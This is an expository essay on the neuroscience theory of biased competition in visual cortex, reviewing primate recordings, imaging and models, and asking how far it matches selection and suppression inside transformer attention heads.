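# Biased competition in the visual cortex and inhibition inside transformers: how far the comparison holds

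## What biased competition claims and how a transformer selects

Biased competition is a theory from neuroscience of visual attention, in which the objects in view suppress one another's representations in the brain and signals from the current task tip the outcome in favour of one of them. Its best-known statement is Desimone and Duncan's *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention* (1995), which built on earlier models from 1973 and 1984.

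Transformers, the networks behind language models, also select among competing candidates. For example, the model has to select one name when a prompt mentions two people, and one sense when a word is ambiguous. Researchers studying the internals of these networks have found components that strengthen some candidates and others that suppress them. The central operation of a transformer is also called "attention", and this shared term has encouraged comparisons with the brain.

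### The theory

Desimone and Duncan use a simple display to introduce two phenomena, limited capacity and selectivity. An experimenter asks people to report the black letters in an array and ignore the white ones, then flashes the array too briefly for them to move their eyes. People report a black N far more often when it is the only black letter than when there are two others. This result illustrates limited capacity, meaning that only a little of what reaches the retina can guide behaviour at any one time. The white letters make almost no difference because people can screen them out, which is what Desimone and Duncan mean by selectivity.

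Other experiments help locate the limit. In a typical experiment, people see two objects at once and have to identify a property of each. They do worse than with one object, even when their eyes stay still, and in an otherwise empty field the distance between the objects hardly matters. The interference disappears when the objects appear about a second apart, although people still have to remember both answers and give them together at the end. So the difficulty seems to lie mostly in taking in the objects rather than in remembering or reporting them. Objects also seem to compete as wholes. Identifying two properties of one object, such as its orientation and contrast, is much easier than identifying one property of each of two objects, and in simple displays it is no harder than identifying a single property.

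Desimone and Duncan propose that objects compete at several points between the eye and the response: for representation in visual cortex, for analysis, and for control of what the person does next. Some competition for control of behavior is inevitable, since the eyes can move to only one place at a time. Their argument that objects also compete within vision itself rests on the receptive field, the part of the visual scene to which a given neuron responds.

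Receptive fields grow along the ventral stream, the chain of cortical areas that supports object recognition. Near the centre of gaze, a typical field spans about 0.2 degrees of visual angle in the first visual area, V1, about 3 degrees in V4, and about 25 degrees in TE, near the end of the chain. (A thumb at arm's length covers roughly 2 degrees.) A large field may help the brain recognise an object wherever it falls, but it also takes in several objects at once. Desimone and Duncan imagine a colour-sensitive neuron that adds up light over its whole field. Its response alone might not distinguish one red object from two yellow ones or three green ones. Each added object reduces what the neuron can convey about the others, and in this sense the receptive field is a resource for which objects compete. A population of neurons with partly overlapping fields can recover some information about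 what is where, so the brain can handle more than one object in parallel, though less well as their number grows.

Bias decides the winner, and it has two sources. Bottom-up bias comes from the stimulus and from standing tendencies of the visual system. An object that is bright, large, fast-moving, unfamiliar or newly arrived has an advantage whatever the person is doing. Top-down bias comes from the task. A person looking for a red pen has to hold some description of it in mind throughout the search. Desimone and Duncan call this description the attentional template, a term from Duncan's earlier work with Glyn Humphreys, and regard it as one aspect of working memory. The template can specify a colour, a shape, a location or a combination of these, and objects that match it gain an advantage over those that do not.

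This explains why visual search slows down when the other items resemble the target. When they look quite unlike it, they match the template poorly and get little support from it, so adding more of them barely slows the search. When they resemble the target, they share in the bias, and each extra one typically adds around 50 milliseconds. Desimone and Duncan argue that all the items compete in parallel, and that attention is the result of that competition, not a separate device that acts on it. In an older view, attention is a spotlight that moves from item to item and enhances whatever it lands on, and the 50 milliseconds is the time it spends on each item.

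If a spotlight of attention scans objects quickly, one at a time, each object should interfere with the next for only a few dozen milliseconds. Duncan and two colleagues had measured interference lasting several hundred milliseconds, which favours parallel competition. But Desimone and Duncan called the matter controversial, and some spotlight models had by then added parallel stages.

Brain damage provides another kind of evidence. In a condition called extinction, some patients with damage on one side of the brain can respond well to a single object on the opposite side of space but miss it when a second object appears on the same side as the damage. The first object is still visible to them but competes less strongly with the second. If attention depends on the balance between the two sides of the brain, damage to both should impair spatial attention less than damage to one, and in monkeys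 it tends to. After a lesion of the parietal cortex in one hemisphere, monkeys that see a stimulus on each side tend to look towards the side of the lesion. A second lesion, in the opposite hemisphere, corrects this tendency.

*Visual attention mediated by biased competition in extrastriate visual cortex* (Desimone, 1998) reduces the neural side of the theory to five tenets. First, stimuli that appear together activate their representations in parallel and then interact, and on average the interaction is mutually suppressive. Second, the interaction is strongest when the stimuli drive neurons in the same local region of cortex. Third, many mechanisms can bias the interaction, rather than a single control system. Fourth, the bias need not be spatial. Fifth, a main source of top-down bias is working memory, specifically the prefrontal cortex. Desimone thought this last tenet was perhaps the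 most speculative.

Research on consciousness gives one reason to look for this kind of competition in language models. According to global workspace theory, as *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) summarises it, specialised processors in the brain compete to place their outputs in a shared workspace of limited capacity. The workspace broadcasts its contents to all the processors, and conscious access accompanies this broadcast. Accordingly, a 2023 report by Butlin, Long and colleagues, whose method *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) builds on, lists a limited-capacity workspace among its 14 indicators of consciousness in AI. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) have since found a small workspace-like set of representations in Anthropic's Claude models, with some competition for entry. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped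 to develop the theory, replied in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the competitive, all-or-none entry they expect had not yet been fully demonstrated, though later analyses suggested it.

### How a transformer selects

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the transformer keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. Its layers run in sequence, and each one reads the vector and adds its output to it. At the first layer, as Gurnee and colleagues explain, the vector encodes little more than the token at that position; by the last layer, it contains the model's prediction. A fixed matrix converts this final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which are all positive and sum to one, and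 the model draws the next token from them.

Within a layer, feedforward blocks work on each position separately, while attention heads move information between positions. At the current position, a head computes a query, a vector that determines what content counts as relevant. For that position and every earlier one, it also computes a key to compare with the query and a value that holds the content to copy. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key to get a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream at the current position.

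If three positions receive weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a fourth is added whose key matches the query as well as the first one's does, the weights become roughly 0.41, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.41. The first position's score is the same as before, but its weight has dropped by about two fifths because the weights have to sum to one.

Within one head, positions can fairly be described as competing for a limited resource. But the resemblance to visual cortex is weaker than it first appears. A layer runs many heads, each with its own attention weights, so a position that gets almost no weight in one head may dominate another. More importantly, the weights affect what the head copies but don't change the vector at a losing position, so any later head can still read from it.

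Transformers and the visual cortex also differ in timing. A forward pass, the computation that produces one prediction, runs once from the first layer to the last, and no later layer can send anything back to an earlier one during that pass. When the model generates text, it appends the token it has chosen and runs the layers again for the new position, whose heads can read from all the earlier positions. What the late layers computed can reach the early layers of the next pass only through the chosen token. Visual cortex has feedback connections at every stage, and the suppression of a losing object builds up over about a fifth of a second while the same neurons go on interacting. Dehaene and Naccache count the near-absence of self-sustaining activity in transformers as a key difference from brains. They add that the depth of the network might make up for some of the missing time, since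 successive layers carry out steps in series, and that generated tokens provide a kind of loop.

### Five criteria

Biased competition combines several claims, which can be separated into five criteria. A transformer component could meet one of them and fail the rest. "Candidate" here means any of several rival items that could be selected, such as a stimulus, word, name, word sense or answer.

1. Mutual suppression. The signal for each candidate is weaker when a rival is present than when the candidate is alone. In a brain, a neuron should respond less to its preferred stimulus when a second stimulus shares its receptive field, and neurons that prefer the second stimulus should show the reverse. In a transformer, the internal signal for a candidate should be weaker when the prompt also contains a rival than when neutral filler takes the rival's place, and this should hold in both directions.

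2. A separate bias signal. Some influence from the task or context, distinct from the candidates' own strength, favours or disfavours one of them. In a brain this would be activity that reflects the attentional template, ideally before any stimulus appears. In a transformer it would be a component whose output depends on the instruction or the context, and which an experimenter can alter so that a different candidate wins while the evidence for each stays the same. A preference for common words would not count, since that is closer to bottom-up bias.

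3. A bias that matters mainly when there is a rival. In a brain, attention should change a neuron's response a good deal when two stimuli share its receptive field, and little when one has the field to itself. In a transformer, removing the biasing component should shift a candidate's signal much more in prompts that contain a rival. The word "mainly" is deliberate, because some recordings do show effects of attention with a single stimulus in the field, at least when the rest of the display is crowded.

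4. A shared limited resource. There has to be something identifiable that the candidates divide between them. In a brain it is the receptive field, and interference should ease when the objects fall in different fields. In a transformer it might be the weights of one head, or a set of representations that can hold only so much. When Gurnee and colleagues had Claude read lists of unrelated words, they could detect only about six of the words read so far in the workspace at any point, however long the list grew. That is good evidence of a limit, though it does not settle whether new words push the old ones out or the old ones simply fade.

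5. Suppression of the loser's own representation over time. In a brain, neurons that code the losing object respond at first and then fall quiet. In a transformer, "time" has to mean either successive layers or successive generated tokens, and the loser should be readable early on and then weaken, compared with a run in which it wins. It is not enough that a head stops copying from the loser's position. In that case the loser has been ignored, and its representation is intact.

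The bias signal is an easy criterion to meet because almost any component that responds to context can supply one, so finding one is weak evidence of biased competition by itself. Mutual suppression and the fading of the loser are much harder to produce in a network that runs once from its first layer to its last, so evidence for either would count for more.

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues is suggestive but leaves most of the criteria open. They fed Claude a blend of two country names in place of one, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the internal state tracked the mixture smoothly. From about a third of the way through the network, it sat close to one country or the other, with a sharp switch at some threshold. One candidate's share of the representation thus shrinks over the layers, which roughly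 meets the fifth criterion. But the proportions of the blend largely determined the outcome, so the experiment doesn't test for a separate bias signal. Nor does it establish mutual suppression, because layers that push any unclear input towards the nearest familiar word could produce the same curve.

### Lowering a number and competing

Much of the evidence from transformers concerns components that lower the score of some candidate. Lowering a score is not enough to match inhibition between neurons, and a small invented example shows what is missing.

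Suppose Paris and Rome are the only plausible next words, each with a logit of 3 and therefore a probability of one half. A component responds to an earlier mention of Rome by subtracting 2 from Rome's logit, which moves the probabilities to about 88% for Paris and 12% for Rome. This suppression doesn't depend on the evidence for Paris, because the component would still subtract 2 from Rome's logit without it. Paris's logit is still 3, and its probability rose only because probabilities have to sum to one.

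If two signals competed, each would depend on the other. Rome's signal might be 3 when Paris is absent and 2 when Paris is present, and Paris's signal would depend on Rome in the same way. Stronger evidence for Paris would lower Rome's signal further, which would in turn reduce Rome's suppression of Paris. In *Competitive brain activity in visual attention*, Duncan, Humphreys and Ward (1997) state that within many of the brain systems that respond to visual input, a gain in activity for one object comes with a loss for the others. They also claim that an object that becomes dominant in one system tends to become dominant in others, because units that respond to the same object support one another. A component that subtracts 2 from Rome has none of this structure, though it may still be useful to the model.

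The distinction affects how much an experiment can prove. Researchers usually study a component by ablation, which means removing its output, or replacing it with an average, and measuring what changes. If Rome's logit rises by 2 after an ablation, the component was lowering it, but Paris may or may not have been involved. To find out, the researcher also has to leave Paris out of the prompt, or make the evidence for it stronger or weaker, and measure how Rome's logit changes.

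## Recordings from monkeys and humans

An experimenter can show an animal one stimulus alone, then add a second and compare a neuron's firing rates. If the animal has learned to attend to one stimulus or the other on cue, the experimenter can change the bias without changing the display. Most of this evidence comes from macaque monkeys, recorded with a fine electrode that picks up one or two neurons at a time. Researchers call a stimulus "good" for a neuron if it makes the neuron fire strongly when it appears alone, and "poor" if it produces little or no response.

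### Target and distractor in one receptive field

Moran and Desimone (1985), in *Selective Attention Gates Visual Processing in the Extrastriate Cortex*, trained monkeys to attend to one location and ignore another. A coloured sample bar appeared at each location, followed later by a test bar at each. If the test bar at the attended location matched the sample there, the monkey had to respond at once to earn a drop of water. If it differed, the monkey had to wait 700 milliseconds.

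When both locations lay inside a V4 neuron's receptive field, the attended bar largely determined the response. The neuron fired well when the monkey attended to the good bar and much less when it attended to the poor one, although the display was the same. Neurons in inferior temporal cortex, the late part of the ventral stream that includes TE, behaved the same way.

Moran and Desimone then placed one of the two locations outside the receptive field. Desimone and Duncan report that attention no longer affected the neuron's response. The monkey was still attending to one bar and ignoring the other, so if attention worked like a spotlight, it should still have had an effect. Attention did not affect neurons in V1 either, but their receptive fields were too small to hold both bars, so the experiment could not test competition there.

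Sereno (1990), in *Commentary on Moran and Desimone's 'spotlight in V4'*, pointed out that location was confounded with colour in most of the recordings. The good and poor bars kept their places, so a monkey that attended to one location was also attending to one colour, such as red. Other experiments had shown that remembering a colour changes how neurons respond to it. When the bars swapped places at random in a second design, the attended bar still determined the response, but much of the effect disappeared. The objection weakens the claim that the monkeys selected purely by location more than it weakens biased competition, in which the bias need not be spatial.

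### Searching for a remembered object

Chelazzi and colleagues (1993) removed location as a cue to the target. A monkey saw a picture at the centre of its gaze, held it in memory over a blank delay, and then saw two pictures away from the centre. It had to move its eyes to the matching picture. The recorded neuron responded strongly to one picture and weakly to the other, and either could be the target.

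Desimone and Duncan give the average response of 22 inferior temporal neurons. At first the neurons responded to the good picture whether or not it was the target. Within 200 milliseconds, their responses depended on where the monkey was about to look. They stayed high if it was about to look at the good picture and fell if it was about to look at the poor one, even though the good picture was still in the receptive field. This difference appeared about 100 milliseconds before the eyes moved, so the eye movement cannot have caused it.

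Desimone describes recordings from a larger set of 88 neurons in the same line of work, including trials in which neither picture was the target. On these trials the response to the pair fell between the responses to each picture alone, so the poor picture was suppressing the response to the good one before any selection. When the good picture was the target, the response had climbed back to about the level for that picture alone by the time of the eye movement. When the poor picture was the target, the response dropped almost to the level for that picture alone. Selection seems to have removed the influence of the other picture, with little sign that it also boosted the response to the target.

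With one picture in each half of the visual field, the neuron's response depended mostly on the picture on the side opposite its own hemisphere, and which picture was the target made little difference. Desimone's explanation is that connections between the hemispheres compete poorly with those within one.

These experiments also produced a candidate for the attentional template. During the blank delay, a neuron fired faster if the monkey was holding its good picture in memory. This was probably not a lingering response to the cue, because the difference disappeared when the monkey saw the same pictures without having to search. Also, when the same cue came up for several trials in a row, firing was already raised before the cue appeared.

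Luck and colleagues (1997) found a similar signal for location. In 26 V4 neurons, the baseline firing rate was higher when the monkey attended to a place inside the receptive field, even before any stimulus appeared there. The monkey had learned where to attend at the start of the block, minutes earlier in some cases, so it must have kept the location in memory. The rise was larger when the attended place was near the most sensitive part of the field. A bias signal this precise could distinguish two stimuli inside one field. In a related test on 29 V4 neurons, the response to a pair of stimuli was strong when the monkey attended to the one that drove the neuron well and much weaker when it attended to the one that drove it poorly.

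Attention to a location can act sooner than a search for a picture. Luck and colleagues saw its effect from the start of the V4 response, about 50 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, so an ignored stimulus does not always get a full response first. In the larger search experiment, the effect appeared at about 170 milliseconds. Desimone suggests that a bias for location can reach a compact patch of cortex, while neurons that share a preference for a shape or colour are scattered.

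Desimone argued that prefrontal cortex is a source of the bias, partly because its neurons keep up their memory-related firing when distracting stimuli appear, while inferior temporal neurons do not. Cooling a small part of prefrontal cortex also makes the delay activity of inferior temporal neurons less selective. In 1998 he thought the definitive experiments had still not been done.

Inferior temporal neurons also show a kind of suppression that does not require a competing object. In one part of this cortex, up to a third of the neurons respond less to a new picture as the monkey becomes familiar with it. Responses also tend to be weaker when a picture repeats one that the monkey has just seen. This repetition suppression is automatic, and in many neurons it persists when the picture's size or position changes. It gives new objects a bottom-up advantage, but the response falls because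 the object itself has been seen before, which is closer to the copy suppression found in some transformers than to competition. The template can counteract this suppression. In a task that relied more heavily on working memory, some neurons responded more strongly to a picture that matched the sample.

### Measuring the competition

Reynolds, Chelazzi and Desimone (1999), in *Competitive Mechanisms Subserve Attention in Macaque Areas V2 and V4*, first measured how two stimuli interact when neither is attended, then measured the effect of attending to one of them. They needed the first measurement because comparing attention to one stimulus with attention to the other does not show how the two interact without attention.

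In their first experiment, a monkey simply kept its eyes on a central spot while they recorded from 18 V4 neurons. The stimuli were bars in four orientations and four colours, which makes 16 in all. One bar, the reference, always appeared at the same position in the receptive field. A second bar, the probe, could be any of the 16 and appeared at another position. Reynolds and colleagues measured the response to the reference alone, to each probe alone and to each pair, and divided every response by the neuron's highest one. They then calculated two indices for each probe:

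- Selectivity index = response to the probe − response to the reference
- Sensory interaction index = response to the pair − response to the reference

The first is negative if the neuron prefers the reference and positive if it prefers the probe. The second is negative if adding the probe lowered the response and positive if it raised it.

According to biased competition, the response to the pair should fall between the responses to the two bars alone. Adding a poor probe to a good reference should lower the response, making both indices negative, and adding a good probe to a poor reference should raise it, making both positive. If the probe drives the neuron as well as the reference does, adding it should change nothing, and both indices should be zero. Plotted against each other, the indices should form a rising line through the origin. If neurons added their inputs, every point would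 lie above zero on the interaction axis, and if any second bar inhibited them, every point would lie below zero.

The slope has a direct meaning. If it is *w*, then pair − reference = *w* × (probe − reference), which rearranges to

pair = *w* × probe + (1 − *w*) × reference.

The response to the pair is a weighted average of the responses to the reference and the probe alone. The weight of the probe, *w*, is 0 when only the reference influences the response and 1 when only the probe does.

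One neuron fired 11.75 times a second in response to its reference stimulus, a vertical green bar. A vertical yellow bar alone produced 4.51 spikes a second, and adding it to the reference reduced the response to 5.31. A tilted green bar alone produced 17.80, and adding it to the reference raised the response to 13.81. The slope for this neuron was 0.67, which means the reference had only a third of the weight, even though it produced a stronger response alone than 13 of the 16 probes did. The influence of a stimulus within a pair is therefore partly independent of the response it produces alone.

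Sixteen of the 18 neurons had slopes between 0 and 1, and the other two had slopes indistinguishable from 0. On average the lines passed almost exactly through the origin. The probe changed the response by a statistically significant amount in 83 pairs, and in 71 of them the change was towards the response to the probe alone.

The same equation shows that each bar can suppress the response to the other. When a neuron prefers the probe, its response to the pair is lower than its response to the probe alone by (1 − *w*) times the difference between its responses to each bar alone. When *w* is near one half, each bar lowers the response of neurons that prefer the other by about half of this difference.

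The second experiment used three monkeys and added V2, the area after V1. Each monkey had to watch a cued location for a diamond and ignore diamonds elsewhere. The cued location was either at one of the two bars in the receptive field or on the far side of the visual field. Since the monkey was looking for a diamond, it had no reason to remember a bar's colour, which weakens Sereno's objection. Both bars produced a reliable response in 124 neurons, giving 346 pairs. Most neurons contributed only a few pairs, so the lines were fitted across neurons. The slopes were close to one half in both areas when attention was elsewhere, and they changed when the monkey attended to either bar.

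| Area | Attention elsewhere | Attending to the reference | Attending to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| V4 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Suppose a V2 neuron responds at 0.8 to the reference alone and 0.2 to the probe alone. With these average weights, it would respond to the pair at about 0.48 when the monkey attends elsewhere, 0.60 when it attends to the reference and 0.40 when it attends to the probe. On average, attention moves the response part of the way towards the neuron's response to the attended bar alone. If the attended bar is the one that evokes the weaker response, the response to the pair falls, which an account based only on enhancement does not predict.

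Reynolds and colleagues also report larger shifts, such as slopes of 0.21 and 0.83 in V4, but only for pairs in which attention had a significant effect. The figures for all pairs better represent the typical neuron. In about a quarter of all pairs, the probe changed the response but attending to the reference made no detectable difference. Firing also rose slightly overall with attention, regardless of which bar the neuron preferred.

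### Imaging and brain damage in humans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, an indirect sign of the activity of many neurons. *Mechanisms of Visual Attention in the Human Cortex* (Kastner and Ungerleider, 2000) describes experiments in which people counted letters at the centre of a screen while four colourful images appeared nearby, either one after another or all together. Each image was shown for the same time in both conditions, but the images could suppress one another only when they appeared together.

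The signal in V1 was similar in both conditions. In V2 it was somewhat lower when the images appeared together, and the reduction was especially large in V4 and in TEO, the next area along. Moving the images 4 degrees apart eliminated the suppression in V2 and reduced it in V4, and 6 degrees reduced it further in V4. Neither distance changed the suppression in TEO, where receptive fields are larger still. The theory predicts this pattern if stimuli compete mainly when they share a receptive field. *Sensory Competition in the Face Processing Areas of the Human Brain* (2011) reports a similar result for faces. The signal in a face-selective region fell when more of the items in a display were faces, with the total number of items held constant, and spacing the faces out reduced the competition.

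Kupers, Kim and Grill-Spector (2024) offer a different explanation in *Rethinking simultaneous suppression in visual cortex via compressive spatiotemporal population receptive fields*. They showed ten people coloured squares, together or in sequence, and varied their size and duration. They summarised the suppression as a slope, where 1 means no suppression and lower values mean more suppression. In a late ventral area, the slope for small squares was 0.40 when each presentation lasted a second and 0.65 when it lasted a fifth of a second. The squares overlapped the receptive fields equally in both cases, so crowding in space cannot explain the difference.

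Kupers and colleagues could predict most of the pattern from compressive summation, in which a response grows less than proportionally with its input. For example, if a response is the square root of the total input, four stimuli of strength 1 shown in turn produce responses that add up to 4, but shown together they produce a response of 2. This reduction doesn't require the stimuli to compete. Their best model applied this compression over both space and time, and a model with compression over space alone predicted too much suppression for the brief squares.

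This weakens the imaging evidence considerably, because a lower signal for simultaneous stimuli no longer points specifically to competition. Compressive summation doesn't explain the single-neuron recordings as easily, because it predicts that adding a second stimulus that excites a neuron should raise the response or leave it level. In the example above, the yellow bar excited the neuron on its own, yet adding it to the green bar cut the response by more than half. The imaging experiment also did not test how attention biases the outcome, because people attended to letters at the centre throughout.

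Extinction, in which a second object makes a patient miss the first, is weaker evidence about where in the brain competition happens. Desimone and Duncan list damage to parietal and frontal cortex, the thalamus, the basal ganglia and several other structures as causes of neglect, the broader tendency to disregard one side of space. They argue that a lesion can remove a function, such as locating objects, and also reduce the competitive weight of everything on one side. Many structures could contribute to that weight, so the lesions do not identify a single source of bias.

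### Evidence that does not fit neatly

Motter (1993) found that attention affected responses in V1, V2 and V4 when one stimulus was inside the receptive field and the others were outside. Moran and Desimone had found no effect in that arrangement. Cueing the monkey to a target lowered the response to that target almost as often as it raised it. Desimone and Duncan point out that the effects appeared only when the display contained many distractors, and that the cue may have affected the responses. Reynolds and colleagues add that stimuli outside a V4 receptive field can excite or inhibit the neuron, so attention may have been acting on competition from those stimuli. But Motter did not measure how the outside stimuli changed the response when the monkey attended elsewhere.

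That reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If stimuli outside the receptive field can compete with a stimulus inside it, an effect of attention on a single stimulus in the field counts against the theory only if the rest of the display is empty or its influence has been measured.

Attention can also strengthen the response to a single stimulus with no obvious rival. In *Increased attention enhances both behavioral and neuronal performance* (1988), Spitzer, Desimone and Moran recorded from V4 in two monkeys during easy and difficult versions of a discrimination task. Responses were larger and more selective in the difficult version, and a control experiment ruled out general arousal as the cause. Reynolds and colleagues put the increase at 18%. Their competition model predicts an average increase of 17.5% for a single attended stimulus, because attention strengthens the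 stimulus's input whether or not there is a rival.

The case for the theory therefore depends on the size of the effect. Among pairs that attention affected, Reynolds and colleagues found responses 69% higher in V4 and 79% higher in V2 when the monkey attended to the preferred bar instead of the poor one. These figures are not directly comparable with the 18%, since they compare attention to one bar with attention to the other. Still, Moran and Desimone's result and later work by Luck and colleagues also indicate that attention has much larger effects when the target and distractor share a receptive field.

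The effect also varies more across the brain than a general theory might suggest. In MT and MST, areas that process motion, Treue and Maunsell (1996) found that when two stimuli were in a neuron's receptive field, the attended one almost completely determined the neuron's response. Groh and colleagues (1996) could not reproduce such strong effects in MT with a different task and different stimuli.

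Researchers still use the theory widely. *The role of event understanding in guiding attentional selection in real-world scenes* (2026) includes it in a model of how people view scenes. The review *Visual attention* (2026) describes a V4 neuron responding to an attended object almost as if the object were alone in its receptive field. Some recent experiments qualify parts of the theory.

The two stimuli in a pair can have very unequal weights even when attention is directed elsewhere. In *Neural coding of multiple motion speeds in visual cortical area MT* (2026), a monkey performed a demanding task on the other side of the visual field while 48 neurons responded to two speeds of motion at once. At slow speeds, the faster motion dominated the response, but as the speeds increased, the response moved towards an equally weighted average. Reynolds and colleagues may therefore have found equal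 weights because they used bars of equal size and brightness. In other displays, bottom-up bias may shift the balance.

*Gamma-band synchronization between neurons in the visual cortex is causal for effective information processing and behavior* (2025) examines how the bias works. Monkeys attended to one of two changing shapes inside the receptive fields of V4 neurons, and each shape drove its own group of V2 neurons. Electrical stimulation of V2 sent extra spikes to V4 at random points in V4's gamma rhythm, a fast fluctuation in neural activity. The paper concludes that synchrony between the areas is a cause of effective processing rather than a by-product. If so, a stimulus could win partly because its signals arrive at the right moment, and the firing rate of its input neurons would not fully explain the outcome.

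The third concerns whether competition in one part of the brain spreads to others, as Duncan, Humphreys and Ward proposed in 1997. *Attentional selection drives information convergence within macaque lateral prefrontal cortex* (2026) tested this in two monkeys. When a monkey selected an object for action, the upper and lower parts of its prefrontal cortex shared information about the object for a sustained period. Representing the same objects in both parts did not seem to be enough to produce this sharing. This narrows the 1997 claim, at least within prefrontal cortex.

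### What a lower firing rate leaves open

An electrode outside a neuron records how often the neuron fires, but not which synapses made it fire less. Suppose a V4 neuron gets most of its drive from V2, and a second stimulus reduces the firing of those V2 neurons. The V4 neuron will fire less even if no inhibitory cell contacts it. It could also fire less because another area has withdrawn excitatory feedback, or because inhibition inside V4 has increased. All three would give the same negative sensory interaction index.

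Reynolds and colleagues included inhibitory connections in their model, but they presented the model to show that biased competition could produce their results, not to describe the real circuit. Models in which neighbouring neurons inhibit one another could also fit the data. Desimone and Duncan distinguish circuits that shut off some of a neuron's inputs from circuits that silence some neurons in a population, but they found too little evidence to choose between them. To identify inhibitory wiring, an experimenter would have to measure currents at the synapses, or switch off particular inhibitory cells and see whether the suppression disappears. Imaging gives even less direct evidence of wiring, because the blood signal it measures combines the activity of many cells.

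### The five criteria in the brain

Mutual suppression has good support. The slopes near one half in V2 and V4, measured with attention directed elsewhere, mean that each stimulus reduces the response of neurons that prefer the other. The evidence for a separate bias signal is also good, because firing rises for a remembered picture or an attended place before the relevant stimulus appears. It is still uncertain where that signal originates and how it acts on the competing inputs.

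The third criterion holds in the form that the bias matters mainly when there is a rival, but not in the stricter form that it matters only then. Moran and Desimone's result would support the stricter form, but Spitzer and colleagues found a moderate effect with a single stimulus, and the interpretation of Motter's results depends on what counts as a rival.

Suppression of the losing stimulus develops over time most clearly in visual search, where inferior temporal neurons respond to a distractor and then largely stop while it is still in view. When the subject already knows which location to attend to, suppression can begin as soon as the neurons respond, so responses to the target and distractor are not always equal at first.

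The shared resource is the least settled of the five. Stimuli interfere less in V2 and V4 as they move apart, which fits the idea that they compete for a receptive field, although compressive summation could explain part of the imaging result. But distant objects also interfere with one another, and extinction occurs between opposite sides of space. Receptive fields in V4 are too small to explain either effect, so some of the competition must occur in areas with larger fields or between whole populations of neurons.

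## The mathematics of competition: neural models and softmax attention

A short equation can reproduce the average responses that Reynolds and colleagues recorded in V2 and V4. The equation for an attention head is almost the same, and this is the best formal argument for comparing biased competition with attention heads. But the neural equation only summarises how the neurons respond, and a circuit that could produce those responses works quite differently from an attention head.

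### One neuron and two stimuli

In the model that Reynolds and colleagues fitted to their recordings, the recorded neuron gets input from two groups of neurons, one for each stimulus. Each group both excites and inhibits it. The neuron's firing rate, *y*, changes over time according to

d*y*/d*t* = (*B* − *y*)*E* − *yI* − *Ay*

*B* is the highest rate the neuron can reach. *E* is the total excitatory input, which is the activity of each group times its excitatory weight, summed over the groups. *I* is the total inhibitory input, calculated in the same way from the inhibitory weights. *A* sets how fast the firing decays without input. Excitation pushes the rate towards *B*, inhibition and decay pull it towards zero, and the neuron settles where these effects cancel:

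*y* = *BE* / (*E* + *I* + *A*)

In their simulations, Reynolds and colleagues set *B* to 1, which is arbitrary, and *A* to 0.2. They drew the weights at random between 0 and 1. They modeled attention to a stimulus by multiplying both its excitatory and inhibitory weights by five. They did not know how the brain strengthens the attended signal, and chose stronger synapses for convenience.

Suppose a neuron's response is *E*/(*E* + *I* + 0.2), where *E* is its excitatory input and *I* its inhibitory input. A good stimulus contributes 1 to *E* and nothing to *I*, while a poor one contributes 0.2 to *E* and 0.8 to *I*. The response is 0.83 to the good stimulus alone, 0.17 to the poor one alone, and 0.55 to both together. Attention multiplies a stimulus's contributions by five. If the animal attends to the good stimulus when both are present, *E* becomes 5.2 and *I* stays at 0.8, so the response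 rises to 0.84. If it attends to the poor one, *E* becomes 2 and *I* becomes 4, so the response falls to 0.32.

The model also explains why the response to a pair is a weighted average. Let *T* be a stimulus's total input, excitatory plus inhibitory. If *A* is small enough to ignore, the response to the pair is

*y*(pair) = [*T*₁/(*T*₁ + *T*₂)] × *y*(1 alone) + [*T*₂/(*T*₁ + *T*₂)] × *y*(2 alone)

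The influence of a stimulus therefore depends on its total input, while the response to it alone depends on how much of that input is excitatory. So a bar that barely drives a neuron by itself can still dominate the neuron's response to a pair.

In 100 simulated neurons, the slope that measures the probe's influence was 0.52 without attention, 0.78 with attention to the probe and 0.18 with attention to the reference. These values are close to those recorded for pairs that attention affected. The model has few adjustable parameters, which makes the fit more impressive, but Reynolds and colleagues chose the values to match these data. The model also accounts for the increased firing before a stimulus appears, because stronger synapses pass on more of the input neurons' spontaneous activity. It predicts that brightening one of two bars will pull the response towards that bar when attention is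 elsewhere.

The two input groups in this model compete only for influence over the neuron they both contact, and neither affects the other's activity. In the simulations, each group stays at an activity of 1 whether or not the other is active. The model therefore doesn't describe how the input neurons' response to a losing stimulus weakens.

### Normalization across a population

Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, apply a similar idea to a whole population of neurons, each with its own receptive field and preferred feature, such as an orientation. Their model uses divisive normalization, in which the input that drives a neuron is divided by the pooled activity of many others:

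*R* = *GD* / (*S* + *σ*)

*D* is the stimulus drive, the response the neuron would give without suppression or attention. *G* is the attention field, which is above 1 for attended places or features and usually 1 elsewhere. *S* is the suppressive drive, an average of *GD* over neurons with a broad range of positions and preferences. The constant *σ* sets how strong a stimulus must be before the response starts to level off. The firing rate is proportional to the amount by which *R* exceeds a threshold.

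Suppose a neuron that prefers upward motion has one stimulus moving up and another moving down in its receptive field. The downward stimulus adds nothing to the neuron's drive, *D*, but adds to *S*, so the response falls. Attention to the upward stimulus raises both *D* and *S*, and the response recovers, whereas attention to the downward stimulus raises only *S*, and the response falls further.

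Reynolds and Heeger also derive simpler formulas for special cases. For a neuron with its preferred stimulus at contrast *c*, and attention confined to that stimulus, the response is proportional to

*gc* / (*gc* + *bc* + *σ*)

where *g* is the attentional gain and *b* is the strength of suppression from the surrounding region. For example, take *σ* = 0.1 and let attention double *g* from 1 to 2. At full contrast (*c* = 1) with nothing in the surround (*b* = 0), the response rises from 0.91 to 0.95, or about 5%. With a surround of the same contrast and *b* = 0.8, it rises from 0.53 to 0.69, or about 31%. So the bias matters more when something else adds to the suppression. But for a faint stimulus alone, at a contrast of 0.1, it rises by a third, from 0.50 to 0.67. The model thus supports the third criterion only in its weaker form, that the bias matters *mainly* when there is a rival.

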